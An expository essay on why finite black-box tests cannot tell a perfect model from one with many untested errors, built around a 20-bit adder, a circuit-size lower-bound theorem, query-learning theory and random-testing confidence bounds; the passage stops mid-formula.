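# Why black-box tests cannot tell a perfect model from one with many untested errors, and what assumptions change that

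## What a finite test is asked to show

Black-box testing means judging a system by its outputs for a set of inputs, without looking at how it works. Most evaluation of AI models takes this form. A benchmark is a list of questions with known answers, and the score is the share that the model gets right. People then use the score to support a wider claim, such as that the model can do arithmetic or that it follows some rule, which also covers questions the model has never been asked. Software engineers were already arguing around 1970 about whether a finite list of answers can support such a claim, and machine learning theorists have recently returned to the question.

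Most of what follows uses one small example. A model takes two 20-bit whole numbers, each between 0 and 1,048,575, and is meant to return their sum. Each input is therefore 40 bits long, and there are $2^{40}$ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. Someone tests a million of them, and every sum is correct. These tests cover less than a millionth of the inputs, but the claim that the model can add 20-bit numbers is about all of them. Most people would have accepted that claim long before the millionth sum.

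(Brute force is just about conceivable here. At a thousand queries a second, trying every input would take some 35 years, and at a million a second less than two weeks. But each extra bit in both numbers multiplies the work by four, and for ordinary 64-bit integers exhaustive testing is hopeless.)

### Terms

A *black-box evaluator* may choose a model's inputs and read its outputs, but may not inspect its code, weights or training. Each input is a *query*, and a judge marks each output right or wrong. The *transcript* records every query and judged output. The evaluator may choose queries at random or based on earlier answers, but the final verdict can use no information about the model beyond the transcript.

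The *task family* is the whole set of inputs that the claim is about, tested or not. For the adder, this is all $2^{40}$ pairs. The *failure set* contains the inputs in the family on which the model is wrong. The *failure indicator* is the function $f$ with $f(x)=1$ when $x$ is in the failure set and $f(x)=0$ otherwise. The *error count* $C(f)$ is the number of inputs in the failure set. A *perfect model* has an empty failure set, so $C(f)=0$. These definitions assume that the same input always gets the same answer. A language model that samples its answers at random would need slightly more careful definitions, but the difficulty described below does not come from randomness, so the adder is deterministic.

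The *error rate* is the probability that the model is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution, so it depends on the distribution chosen. If the adder fails on exactly one pair, its error rate on uniformly random inputs is $1/2^{40}$, roughly one in a trillion, but its error rate for a user who adds only that pair is 1.

"The model can add" could mean that the model is rarely wrong on inputs drawn from a particular distribution, or that it is right on every input, so its failure set is empty. Random sampling can support the first claim whatever the model is like inside. The second claim requires an error rate of zero under every distribution, whereas a model with a tiny error rate under one distribution can still fail on billions of inputs.

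Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) explains why anyone would want the stronger claim, and the explanation still seems right. His example was a circuit at his university for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each they would take more than 10,000 years, so the multiplier will perform practically none of them in its working life. Its users still want every product to be correct, because they do not know in advance which few they will need and because a programmer who writes "the product" has deliberately stopped thinking about particular factors.

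Dijkstra also pointed out that if a program has $N$ components, each correct with probability $p$, the whole program is correct with probability roughly $p^N$, which is close to zero for large $N$ unless $p$ is extremely close to 1. The chance of an error also grows when one component is used repeatedly. An adder with an error rate of one in a million, called a million times on independent inputs, has only about a 37% chance of making no mistakes.

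### Evaluation as inference

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) formalize the question in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models the evaluator might be testing (trained checkpoints, neural networks, circuits up to some size) and a family of tasks. Each task has a distribution over test items and a judge. For addition, each pair $(a,b)$ is a separate task with a single item, and the judge returns 1 if the model's answer differs from $a+b$.

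A *capability*, in their definition, is any function of the model's judged behaviour over the whole task family. Examples include the error count, the worst-case risk (the highest failure probability on any task in the family), and the complete list of each task's risk. Because the definition doesn't refer to a test, a benchmark score is evidence about a capability rather than a capability itself, unless the benchmark contains the entire family.

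An *evaluation protocol* then has two parts: a rule for choosing queries, possibly adaptive and randomized, and a rule that turns the transcript into an estimate $\hat{C}$. For a numerical capability such as the error count, the protocol meets the standard $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ if

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{C}-C(f)|\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta \quad\text{for every model in } \mathcal{F}.$$

The standard is hard to meet mainly because it must hold "for every model in $\mathcal{F}$". The evaluator does not know which member of the class is being tested, so a protocol that does well on most members but badly misjudges one has not met the standard. The difficulty depends on what $\mathcal{F}$ contains. If it has only two members, a perfect adder and a model that answers 0 to everything, the single query 1 + 1 is enough to tell them apart. With more models in the class, the evaluator needs more queries,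 sometimes many more.

Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the task family completely. They count only queries and put no limit on computing time or cleverness. Both choices favour the evaluator, which makes any negative result stronger.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the same conference, make a related complaint using psychometrics, the statistics of human testing. They argue that a benchmark score is an inference that depends on a theory of what capability means, and that nearly all current evaluations leave this theory unstated. In practice it is usually the oldest theory in the field, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. Capability is then simply average accuracy. This theory suits a tired student who slips now and then, but not a model with a fixed failure set, which fails on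 the same inputs every time, so that repeating the same million questions would reveal nothing new.

### The matching transcript

Now let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every possible function from 40-bit inputs to answers. Then an evaluator must test every input to certify the adder.

Let $Q$ be the set of inputs the evaluator queries when it tests a perfect model, and let $S$ be any non-empty set of inputs outside $Q$. Suppose a second model returns the correct sum everywhere except on $S$, where it returns a wrong answer. When the same evaluator tests the second model, its first query is the same as before because it has not yet received any answers. That query lies in $Q$, so both models give the same answer, which makes the next query the same, and so on to the end. The two transcripts are therefore identical, and if the evaluator declares the first model perfect, it declares the second one perfect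 too. This is true whether the evaluator receives raw answers or only right-or-wrong marks, because both models return the correct sums on $Q$.

Choosing queries at random helps only a little. After any particular run, one can still find a flawed model that matches the perfect one on every query in that run. Since each run of a million queries tests only a millionth of the inputs, some particular input must be missed in nearly every run. A model that fails only on that input will nearly always pass.

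The set $S$ can have any size from 1 to 1,099,510,627,776, the number of sums the evaluator did not test. Correct answers to a million sums are consistent with $2^{1{,}099{,}510{,}627{,}776}$ different failure sets, exactly one of which is empty.

The argument proves too much, because it applies equally to a pocket calculator. Exactly half of the failure sets consistent with the transcript contain any given untested pair. Someone who gave all those sets equal weight would, after a million correct sums, still consider the next untested sum as likely to be wrong as right, which is not how anyone does or should reason about adders.

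The problem is the choice of $\mathcal{F}$. Almost all of those failure sets have no pattern, so the only way to write one down is as a table with one bit per input, which takes about 137 gigabytes. There are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs of at most $L$ bits, so programs that fit into one gigabyte can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible failure sets. Some language models are bigger than 137 gigabytes, so this count doesn't rule out much for 20-bit numbers, but for 30-bit numbers the table would take 144 petabytes. Real models have limited size and are trained for a purpose, so they are not arbitrary functions.

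Theorists often express a limit on size in terms of circuits. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a string of input bits into one or more output bits, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit of fewer than two hundred gates can add two 20-bit numbers column by column with carries.

The evaluator could therefore reply that a few thousand bits are enough to describe a circuit that small, and that they have collected a million answers. If whatever does the adding inside the model is similarly compact, perhaps the answers identify it and rule out the wild alternatives, which nothing compact could produce. This is a good reply, and the matching-transcript argument does not rebut it. For that reason, Wu and colleagues mention the unrestricted case only in passing and focus on a theorem about circuits of bounded size.

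### Earlier versions of the problem

This debate is older than machine learning. At a NATO conference on software engineering in 1969, Alan Perlis argued that much of the complexity of programs is spurious, and that a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem. The work lay in finding the right cases. Dijkstra replied that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. The famous version of his reply, in his *Notes*, is a corollary to the discussion of the multiplier, and people who quote it tend to leave out its condition. Dijkstra held that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible *as long as one treats the mechanism as a black box*. His remedy was to take the internal structure into account.

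A few years later, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) formalized Perlis's hope in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proving that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem uses a *criterion*, a rule that determines which sets of test inputs are good enough. A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the program passes either all the test sets that meet the criterion or none of them. It is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one test set meeting it would pass them all. Since an error would make the program fail at least one of those sets, the program has no errors.

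The theorem's logic is sound, but applying it requires knowing that the criterion is reliable and valid. Goodenough and Gerhart themselves said that the theorem's practical value depends on showing when a test is reliable. This is a demanding requirement for the adder. Suppose a criterion accepts some test set that omits the input $x$. A model that is wrong only at $x$ passes that set. If the criterion is reliable for this model, the model also passes every other accepted set, so the criterion is not valid for it. Hence the only criterion that is both reliable and valid for all conceivable adders is to test every input. This is the matching-transcript argument restated in Goodenough and Gerhart's 1975 terms. For programs in general, William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements.

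One response was to narrow the class of programs. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow accepted that the general problem has no solution and considered only software control structures that can be modeled by a finite-state machine (a device with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them). *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a 1976 technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, gives a more general result. If two programs both belong to a known finite set of programs, a finite set of test points is enough to show that they are equivalent, and the expected number of points is at most the logarithm of the number of programs in the set.

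The logarithm bounds the expected number of test points, but the worst case can be much larger. Consider the class that consists of the perfect adder and every adder that fails on exactly one input. It has $2^{40}+1$ members, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 40. Each faulty adder can be identified with a single test point, the input where it fails. The perfect adder, which is the one the evaluator wants to certify, requires testing all $2^{40}$ inputs, because each untested input leaves one faulty adder that has not been ruled out.

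Later sections call restrictions like Chow's *structural assumptions*. These are restrictions on models, tasks or distributions that let the answers on tested inputs constrain the answers on untested ones. A restriction can greatly reduce the number of candidate models without being a structural assumption, as the one-failure class shows.

Philosophers know a version of the puzzle that is also about addition. In a book of 1982 on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks someone what they have meant by "plus" all along. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lays out the case, this person has never added numbers as large as 57. The sceptic proposes that they have been following a different rule, "quus":

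$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Kripke observes, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function. His worry is more fundamental than the evaluator's, because the sceptic suspects that nothing *makes it true* that someone meant plus. The evaluator knows that the model computes some definite function but can't tell which one.

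If the threshold in quus is raised from 57 to 1,000, an evaluator could spend the whole budget on the exactly one million pairs in which both numbers are below 1,000 and see only correct sums, even though the model is wrong on every other input in the family. This model can be described in one line, so the appeal to compactness does not exclude it. But it is easy to detect, because it fails on nearly every input and one query picked uniformly at random would almost certainly reveal an error. The one-failure adder is just as short to describe and very hard to detect, but it has only one error. These examples leave open whether a compact model can have a great many errors and still go undetected by an evaluator who chooses queries well.

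## How a small program can hide many errors

Suppose someone inserts one line into the code of a correct adder: if the first number is 700,000 and the second is between 100,000 and 374,876, return the sum plus one. The code is hardly longer, but the adder is now wrong on exactly 274,877 inputs. An evaluator who tests a million inputs picked uniformly at random has about a 78% chance of seeing only correct sums.

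If the evaluator doesn't know where the bad stretch lies, even the best choice of inputs raises the chance of finding an error only from 22% to about 25%. Wu and colleagues generalize this in Theorem 3.10, which shows that a million correct sums don't guarantee that a program is free of errors, even if the program is small.

### The theorem

Let $\mathcal{F}_{n,s}$ be the class of all functions from $n$ input bits to one output bit that can be computed by a circuit of at most $s$ gates. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows in advance only that the model's failure indicator $f$ belongs to this class. A query at $x$ reveals $f(x)$. After at most $T$ queries, the evaluator must give an estimate $\hat{C}$ that is within $M$ of the error count $C(f)$.

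Wu and colleagues prove that there is a constant $c$ such that the following holds for all sufficiently large $n$ and every $s\ge cn$. If

$$T\,(2M+1)\ \le\ 2^{\,n-2},$$

then no evaluator who makes at most $T$ queries can achieve

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{C}-C(f)|\le M\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac{2}{3}\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal{F}_{n,s}.$$

This covers adaptive and randomized evaluators alike.

The circuit size $s$ matters only through the requirement $s\ge cn$. A larger $s$ only adds candidates to the class, so a task that is impossible for small circuits stays impossible for big ones. Allowing bigger models a larger margin $M$ doesn't help the evaluator either, as long as the product on the left stays below $2^{n-2}$.

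For the adder, $n=40$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$. Since $2^{38}$ is 274,877,906,944, the condition allows $2M+1$ to be as large as 274,877, which makes $M$ equal to 137,438. So an evaluator with a million queries cannot promise to count the errors to within 137,438, even with permission to be wrong one time in three. The trouble comes from a perfect model and a model with 274,877 errors, which look the same too often. (On uniformly random inputs those errors amount to a rate of only about one in four million.)

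The theorem can be used at $n=40$, even though it is stated for "sufficiently large $n$". The probability argument works at any size, and the circuit it needs is small enough to write out for 40 bits.

### The proof

Writing the 20 bits of the first number before the 20 bits of the second turns each input into a single whole number $x$ between 0 and $2^{40}-1$. For example, the pair (700,000, 100,000) becomes 734,003,300,000. This numbering puts the inputs in order, and an *interval* is a run of consecutive inputs. The proof uses intervals of length $W=2M+1$, which is 274,877 for the adder. Within an interval this short, the first number takes at most two values.

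To choose a model at random, we draw an interval $I$ of length $W$, with every position equally likely, and then toss a fair coin. On heads, we give the evaluator a perfect model. On tails, we give the evaluator one that is wrong on every input in $I$ and right on all others. The evaluator may know this procedure, including $W$, but not the result of the toss or the position of $I$.

Suppose first that the evaluator is deterministic. Let $Q_0$ be the set of at most $T$ inputs it queries when every answer is correct. As in the matching-transcript argument, this set is fixed in advance even if the evaluator is adaptive, because each correct sum is determined by its input, and so the next query is determined too. The evaluator can query inputs outside $Q_0$ only after it sees a wrong sum, which already shows that the model is imperfect.

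Each query lies in at most $W$ of the possible intervals, so $T$ queries together lie in at most $TW$ of them. There are about $2^n$ possible intervals (the exact number comes up below). The chance that the random interval contains a query is therefore

$$\Pr(I\cap Q_0\neq\emptyset)\ \le\ \frac{TW}{2^n}\ \le\ \frac14,$$

where the last step is the condition in the theorem.

With probability at least 3/4, then, the interval misses $Q_0$. In that case the transcript is the same on heads as on tails, and the evaluator gives the same estimate both times. Call it $e$. If $e\le M$, it is too far from the true count on tails, because $2M+1-e$ is more than $M$. If $e>M$, it is too far from the true count on heads, which is zero. (This is why $W$ is $2M+1$. It is the shortest length for which no single estimate is acceptable in both cases.) The coin is fair and has nothing to do with where the interval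 fell, so the evaluator is wrong at least half the time when the interval misses $Q_0$. Overall the evaluator is wrong with probability at least

$$\frac34\times\frac12=\frac38,$$

which is more than 1/3.

The best evaluator reports zero errors after a clean transcript. This is correct whenever the coin shows heads, which has probability 1/2. Queries help only when the coin shows tails and a query lands in the interval, which adds at most 1/8. The evaluator is therefore correct with probability at most 5/8, compared with 1/2 for one that makes no queries and always reports zero.

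An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the model is perfect, and who takes the proof's procedure literally, should be about 57% confident after a million correct sums. The tests provide even less evidence when the interval of errors is shorter. With 10,995 consecutive errors instead of 274,877, the evaluator misses them at least 99% of the time.

### Evaluators who toss coins

The argument so far is for deterministic evaluators. Yao's minimax principle extends it to randomized ones.

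An evaluator that tosses coins during the test could just as well toss them all beforehand. Once the results are fixed, the evaluator is deterministic, so a randomized evaluator is a random choice among deterministic ones. Each of those fails with probability at least 3/8 on the random model above, so the randomized evaluator does too. That probability is an average over models, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so the randomized evaluator must fail with probability at least 3/8 on at least one particular model.

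Raskhodnikova (2025) presents the same reasoning as a table in *Sublinear Algorithms*, her lecture slides at Boston University. Adapted to this setting, the table has a row for each model and a column for each deterministic evaluator, with a 1 where the evaluator is right about the model and a 0 where it is wrong. Suppose the models are assigned probabilities such that every deterministic evaluator is wrong with probability greater than a third. Then an evaluator that chooses among the columns at random is also wrong with probability greater than a third on average over the models, so it must be wrong that often on at least one model.

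*Minimax Principle*, a page of University of Waterloo course notes, mildly objects to the name. This proof uses the easy direction, which the notes suggest could even be called trivial. The full, stronger principle is that for any such problem, some distribution of inputs is hard enough to give exactly the right bound for randomized algorithms. So anyone trying to prove a limit of this kind knows that a suitable distribution exists, but not what it looks like.

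The half-and-half trick is common. The Waterloo notes use it for deciding whether a graph is *bipartite*, meaning that its points can be split into two groups with lines only between the groups. Half the time the algorithm gets a complete bipartite graph, and half the time it gets the same graph with one extra line at a random place inside a group. An algorithm that checks only a small share of the pairs of points will usually miss the extra line, and must then give the same answer in both cases.

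The bad model that Yao's principle produces depends on the evaluator's method, though not on the random choices made in a particular run. The principle therefore doesn't give a single model that fools every evaluator. For example, someone who always tests 700,000 + 250,000 will catch the adder at the start of this section. A randomly placed interval of errors comes close to fooling every evaluator. Whoever places it doesn't need to know the evaluator's plans, and any given million queries will still miss it about three times in four.

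### The small circuit

The theorem is about circuits of bounded size, so the proof must also show that a small circuit can compute the failure indicator of an interval. This step extends the result beyond the matching-transcript argument.

The indicator has to check that $x$ is at least $a$, where the interval starts, and that $x$ is less than $a+W$. Each check compares $x$ with a fixed number, which a circuit called a comparator can do with only about one gate per bit. The comparator starts with the result "yes" and goes through the bits from lowest to highest. Where the fixed number has a 1, the new result is "this bit of $x$ is 1 AND the old result was yes". Where it has a 0, the new result is "this bit of $x$ is 1 OR the old result was yes". The old result therefore matters only when the current bits are equal, which is correct because a higher bit outweighs all the lower ones together.

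For 40 bits, each comparator uses 40 gates. Two comparators, a NOT gate to reverse the second and an AND gate to join them use 82 gates in total. The count grows in proportion to $n$, which is the reason for the condition $s\ge cn$.

These 82 gates compute the failure indicator. The faulty adder runs a correct adder and the indicator side by side, and flips the last binary digit of the sum whenever the indicator gives 1. The flip takes four more gates. A correct adder takes fewer than two hundred, so the whole faulty adder fits into three hundred. In general, a faulty model can be built from a correct model, the comparators and a little wiring. This holds however large or complicated the correct model is, because the fault is attached without changing it.

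The attachment stays small because the failures form an interval. Specifying 274,877 failures scattered arbitrarily over the inputs would take about 6.4 million bits, but an interval of known length takes only 40 bits to specify where it starts. Wu and colleagues point out in a footnote that an arbitrary set need not have such a small circuit.

### A slip in the printed bound

The printed proof contains a small mistake, which turns out to be harmless. It lets the starting point $a$ range from 0 to $2^n-W$, so that the interval doesn't run off the end of the line. That gives $2^n-W+1$ starting points. But when it bounds the chance of a hit, it divides by $2^n$. An input in the middle of the line lies in exactly $W$ of the intervals, so the chance of hitting the random interval with that one query is

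$$\frac{W}{2^n-W+1},$$

which is slightly more than $W/2^n$. The difference can be noticeable in extreme cases. With a single query and $W$ just under a quarter of all inputs, the true chance is close to 1/3, while the printed bound is 1/4.

The theorem still holds despite the slip. Since $T$ is at least 1, the condition $TW\le 2^{n-2}$ means that $W$ is at most $2^{n-2}$, so there are at least $3\cdot2^{n-2}+1$ starting points. The chance of a hit is then at most $2^{n-2}/(3\cdot 2^{n-2}+1)$, which is just below 1/3. The interval therefore escapes with probability above 2/3, and half of that is above 1/3, as the theorem requires. The slip lowers the bound from 3/8 to just above 1/3, which leaves almost no margin. It has no visible effect for the adder, because rounding $W$ down to a whole number more than makes up for the missing starting points.

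Letting the intervals wrap around restores the printed 3/8. An interval that reaches the last input then continues from input 0, so every one of the $2^n$ inputs is a possible starting point, each query lies in exactly $W$ intervals, and the bound of 1/4 is correct as stated. The circuit hardly changes, since an interval that wraps uses an OR gate in place of the AND.

Disjoint blocks also work and may be the easiest version to remember. Raskhodnikova uses them to show that an algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries to tell a string of zeros from one in which at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the entries are ones. Her string corresponds to the complete table of the failure indicator. Cutting the adder's inputs into consecutive blocks of 274,877 gives 4,000,013 full blocks, with a few inputs left over. If one of these blocks, chosen at random, is the failure set, a million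 queries can touch at most a million of the four million blocks, so they miss the faulty block with probability at least 3/4. The same holds in general, because the condition makes $2^n/W$ at least $4T$, and since $4T$ is a whole number, at least $4T$ full blocks fit.

### More answers than bits

The evaluator's best reply was that a million answers are far more data than it takes to describe a small circuit. The faulty adder has three hundred gates, and listing each gate's type and two inputs takes only five or six thousand bits. Yet the evaluator still fails, and Wu and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the queries outnumber the bits in the model's description.

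The reply wrongly assumes that each answer gives about one bit of information. In a game of twenty questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from a million, but only if each question splits the remaining objects roughly in half. "Is it larger than a cat?" is a good question for this reason, whereas the answer to "Is it the Eiffel Tower?" will almost certainly be no, which rules out only one object.

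Nearly all queries to the adder are of the Eiffel Tower kind. One correct sum rules out at most 274,877 of the 1.1 trillion possible intervals, or one in four million, so a million correct sums rule out at most a quarter of them. The evaluator has then learned at most $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.42, of the 40 bits needed to specify the interval's starting point.

An incorrect sum, by contrast, provides about 22 bits at once, because it leaves at most 274,877 intervals. The evaluator's queries can therefore be very informative, but they almost never are, and a run of correct sums includes no such queries.

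As with the one-failure class, reducing the number of candidates is not enough. The proof uses only about $2^{40}$ intervals and the empty set, yet hundreds of thousands of errors can still stay hidden, because the intervals overlap so little that hardly any two of them can be ruled out by the same query.

*Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys quantities that predict the number of queries better than the size of the class does. One is the *teaching dimension*, which is the number of labelled examples a teacher who knows the right answer needs to convince a student when that answer is the hardest member of the class to teach.

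For the intervals in the proof, a teacher can identify any faulty model with two examples, its first and last failures, because only one interval of the known length contains both. The perfect model is again much harder to teach, because the teacher has to show at least one correct answer from every possible interval. The smallest set that does so has 4,000,013 examples, spaced evenly along the line. Even with an all-knowing teacher choosing the queries, an evaluator would need more than four million of them to be certain that a perfect adder has no fault of this kind.

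### What one counterexample would do

Suppose a user now reports that the adder got 700,000 + 250,000 wrong. The interval must contain this input, so it has at most 274,877 possible starting points, all at or just before the input. The evaluator queries the middle one. If the sum there is wrong, the interval starts there or earlier, and if it is right, the interval starts later. Each query halves the possibilities, and 274,877 is between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so nineteen queries are always enough. If the evaluator knows that the failures form an interval but not how long it is, separate searches for the two ends take at most about 80 queries.

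Given a single failure, nineteen queries are enough to locate the interval exactly, even though a million queries could not reveal whether it existed. This effect is familiar in *active learning*, the study of learners who choose which examples to have labelled. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) compares learners who can only ask for labels with learners who can also ask for a counterexample to their current guess. Learning an interval to within error $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels from scratch, but only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ once the learner has one example inside it.

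Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) gave the standard account of the difference. In it, a learner tries to identify an unknown set by asking an oracle certain kinds of questions. In a *membership query*, the learner names one element and asks whether it is in the set. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a whole set and asks whether it is the right one. If it isn't, the oracle supplies a counterexample, an element that belongs to one of the two sets but not the other.

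Each black-box test is a membership query about the failure set, which checks whether the model is wrong on a given input. Certification would take one equivalence query, which proposes that the failure set is empty. A "yes" would mean that the model is perfect, and a "no" would come with a failing input. The evaluator wants to answer this equivalence query using a manageable number of membership queries, and Theorem 3.10 gives a lower bound on how many are needed.

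Angluin's lower bounds already cover much of this. She considered a family of $N$ sets in which every pair has the same intersection, and showed that exactly identifying one of the sets takes at least $N-1$ membership queries in the worst case. Disjoint blocks form such a family, with an empty intersection, so finding the faulty block among the adder's 4,000,013 can take 4,000,012 queries.

Her proof uses an adversary instead of a random choice. The adversary answers "no" to every element outside the centre, and each "no" rules out at most one set, the one containing that element. Because the adversary doesn't commit to a set in advance, the argument is shorter but establishes less about evaluators who toss coins. Wu and colleagues handle those evaluators by fixing the model before the test begins, and they ask only for an approximate count.

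One of Angluin's examples shows that even a compact machine can take many membership queries to identify. A finite-state machine with $n+2$ states can accept a single string of $n$ bits and reject all others. For $n=40$, the machine has only 42 states, but finding the string it accepts can take $2^{40}-1$ membership queries. If the learner can also make equivalence queries, it can identify any such machine in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. The improvement comes from the counterexamples, since the machines are the same in both cases.

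If the learner may propose any set at all, it can find the target with few queries, using equivalence queries alone. In the majority-vote method that Angluin describes, the learner proposes the set of all elements that more than half of the remaining candidates contain. Any counterexample is an element the majority was wrong about, so it eliminates at least half of the candidates. With $N$ candidates, about $\log_2 N$ equivalence queries suffice, which is about 40 for the intervals in the adder. The evaluator's arithmetic about bits is therefore correct for these queries, but a black-box evaluator can't ask them.

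Angluin doubted that even a human expert could reliably answer an equivalence query, and suggested random testing as a practical substitute. The learner draws random examples and treats any example on which its proposal is wrong as a counterexample. If it finds none, it proceeds as though the answer had been "yes". A proposal that is wrong on a random example with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ survives $q$ draws with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$.

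But the guarantee is now only approximate. In Angluin's example of sets with a single $n$-bit member, the number of random draws grows only in proportion to $n$. If none of them hits the unknown member, her learner guesses a string that has not been drawn. That guess is very probably wrong, but it still counts as a success because, with high probability, it differs from the truth only on strings that rarely occur. An evaluator therefore cannot use this guarantee to determine whether the failure set is *empty*.

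### From circuits to neural networks

Theorem 3.10 is about Boolean circuits. Wu and colleagues "expect analogous black-box impossibility phenomena" for neural networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but their paper does not prove this.

The proof uses circuits only to check that the class contains the perfect model and every model whose failures form an interval. The rest is counting and would work for any class that passes the same check. The check is easy for simple neural networks. An artificial neuron that multiplies the 40 input bits by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{39}$, adds the results and switches on when the total reaches $a$ is a comparator. Two comparators and a third neuron that combines their outputs make the failure indicator.

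A comparator is harder to build in a transformer. A transformer receives numbers as chunks of text, and its internal functions are mostly smooth, while a comparator's output changes abruptly. It also computes with limited precision, which makes it awkward to use a weight of $2^{39}$ alongside a weight of 1. Comparing numbers bit by bit requires no large weights, so a suitable construction probably exists for transformers of moderate size, but someone would have to write it down and count its parameters.

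Even then, the result would cover every weight setting the architecture allows, including settings that no training run would reach. The theorem might not apply if an evaluator had good reason to exclude the interval models from the class. If, for example, the failure indicator has to be a parity function, which gives 1 when an odd number of selected input bits are 1, a handful of random queries is enough to tell a perfect model from one with errors.

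## How many errors can stay hidden, and at what rate

The adder with 274,877 consecutive errors fails on one uniformly random pair in four million. At a billion such additions a day, it would produce about 250 wrong sums. A bank would find that intolerable, but most people using the same adder in a pocket calculator would never notice an error.

The low rate follows from the theorem's own condition. Write $W=2M+1$ as before, and divide both sides of $TW\le 2^{n-2}$ by $T\cdot 2^n$:

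$$\frac{W}{2^n}\ \le\ \frac{1}{4T}.$$

In the theorem's hard case, hidden errors affect at most one input in $4T$. An evaluator who makes a thousand queries could miss errors on one input in 4,000, which for the adder is about 275 million inputs. With a million queries, the maximum falls to one in four million.

The number of hidden errors can still be enormous, because it grows with the size of the task family. Two 64-bit numbers make a 128-bit input, and about $8.5\times10^{31}$ errors can then stay hidden after a million queries, at the same error rate. Wu and colleagues conclude that black-box evaluation cannot reliably distinguish perfect performance from performance "with many errors". This is correct about counts, but it does not mean that a model that is wrong on a tenth of uniformly random inputs could pass a million well-chosen tests.

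### What fresh tests establish

A *fresh test* is an input that the evaluator draws at random after the model is fixed, so that neither the model nor its maker could have known it. Suppose the model fails on $W$ of the $2^n$ inputs and the evaluator draws uniformly. Each draw misses the failure set with probability $1-W/2^n$. If the draws are independent, the chance that $T$ of them reveal at least one error is

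$$1-\Big(1-\frac{W}{2^n}\Big)^T\ \approx\ 1-e^{-TW/2^n}.$$

The formula includes the number of failures but not their arrangement, so the chance of detection is the same whether they form an interval, follow an intricate rule or have no pattern. For the adder and a million fresh tests, the chances are as follows.

| Wrong inputs | Error rate | Chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.00009% |
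| 10,995 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 274,877 | 1 in 4 million | 22% |
| 1.1 million | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 3.3 million | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 11 million | 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |

The 95% row gives the usual way to report a clean record. Setting $(1-p)^T=0.05$ and solving for the error rate $p$ gives roughly $\ln(20)/T$. Since $\ln 20$ is 2.996, the error rate after $T$ clean tests is at most about $3/T$ with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is the zero-failure case of an exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

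So a million clean sums bound the adder's error rate at about three in a million, or 3.3 million wrong inputs. "95% confidence" here means that any model with a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. (It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which would also depend on how common bad models are.)

The guarantee requires no assumption about the model, but the test inputs must be drawn independently from the distribution that the claim is about. It fails if the model's maker knew the tests in advance or if users' inputs come from a different distribution.

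Random testing also takes many runs when the allowed failure rate is very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that must fail at most once in a billion runs, for which the rule of three requires three billion clean runs. If someone can prove the program correct except on a region that random inputs hit with probability $w$, the evaluator only has to sample inside that region, and the number of tests falls by a factor of $1/w$. A proof covering 99% of the inputs would reduce three billion runs to thirty million.

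### Detecting errors and counting them

Random tests come close to the theorem's limit. If a wrong sum makes the evaluator reject the model and a clean record makes them accept it, a perfect adder always passes, and one with $W$ errors passes with probability at most 1/3 once

$$T\ \ge\ \ln 3\cdot\frac{2^n}{W},$$

which is about 4.4 million tests for 274,877 errors. The theorem rules out anything up to a quarter of $2^n/W$, so even the cleverest choice of queries could save at most a factor of 4.4. For telling zero errors from $W$ or more, the impossibility result is therefore tight up to a constant.

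Estimating an arbitrary error count can take far more tests than detecting that errors exist. A perfect model never fails, so a single wrong sum is enough to show that the adder is imperfect. If the adder is wrong on about half its inputs, however, no single answer reveals the error rate, and the evaluator has to rely on the proportion of wrong answers. In $T$ random tests, that proportion typically differs from the true rate by about $1/(2\sqrt{T})$. To reduce that difference to 137,438 inputs out of $2^{40}$, the evaluator needs about 16 trillion tests, nearly fifteen times as many as there are inputs. Even without repeating any inputs, the evaluator would have to test about 94% of them.

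If the allowed error in the rate is $\varepsilon$, Theorem 3.10 gives a lower bound of order $1/\varepsilon$ on the number of queries, while random sampling uses order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem doesn't show how much of this gap a cleverer evaluator could close when the failure indicator has a small circuit.

For estimating a model's average loss by sampling, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, give upper and lower bounds that match, of order

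$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

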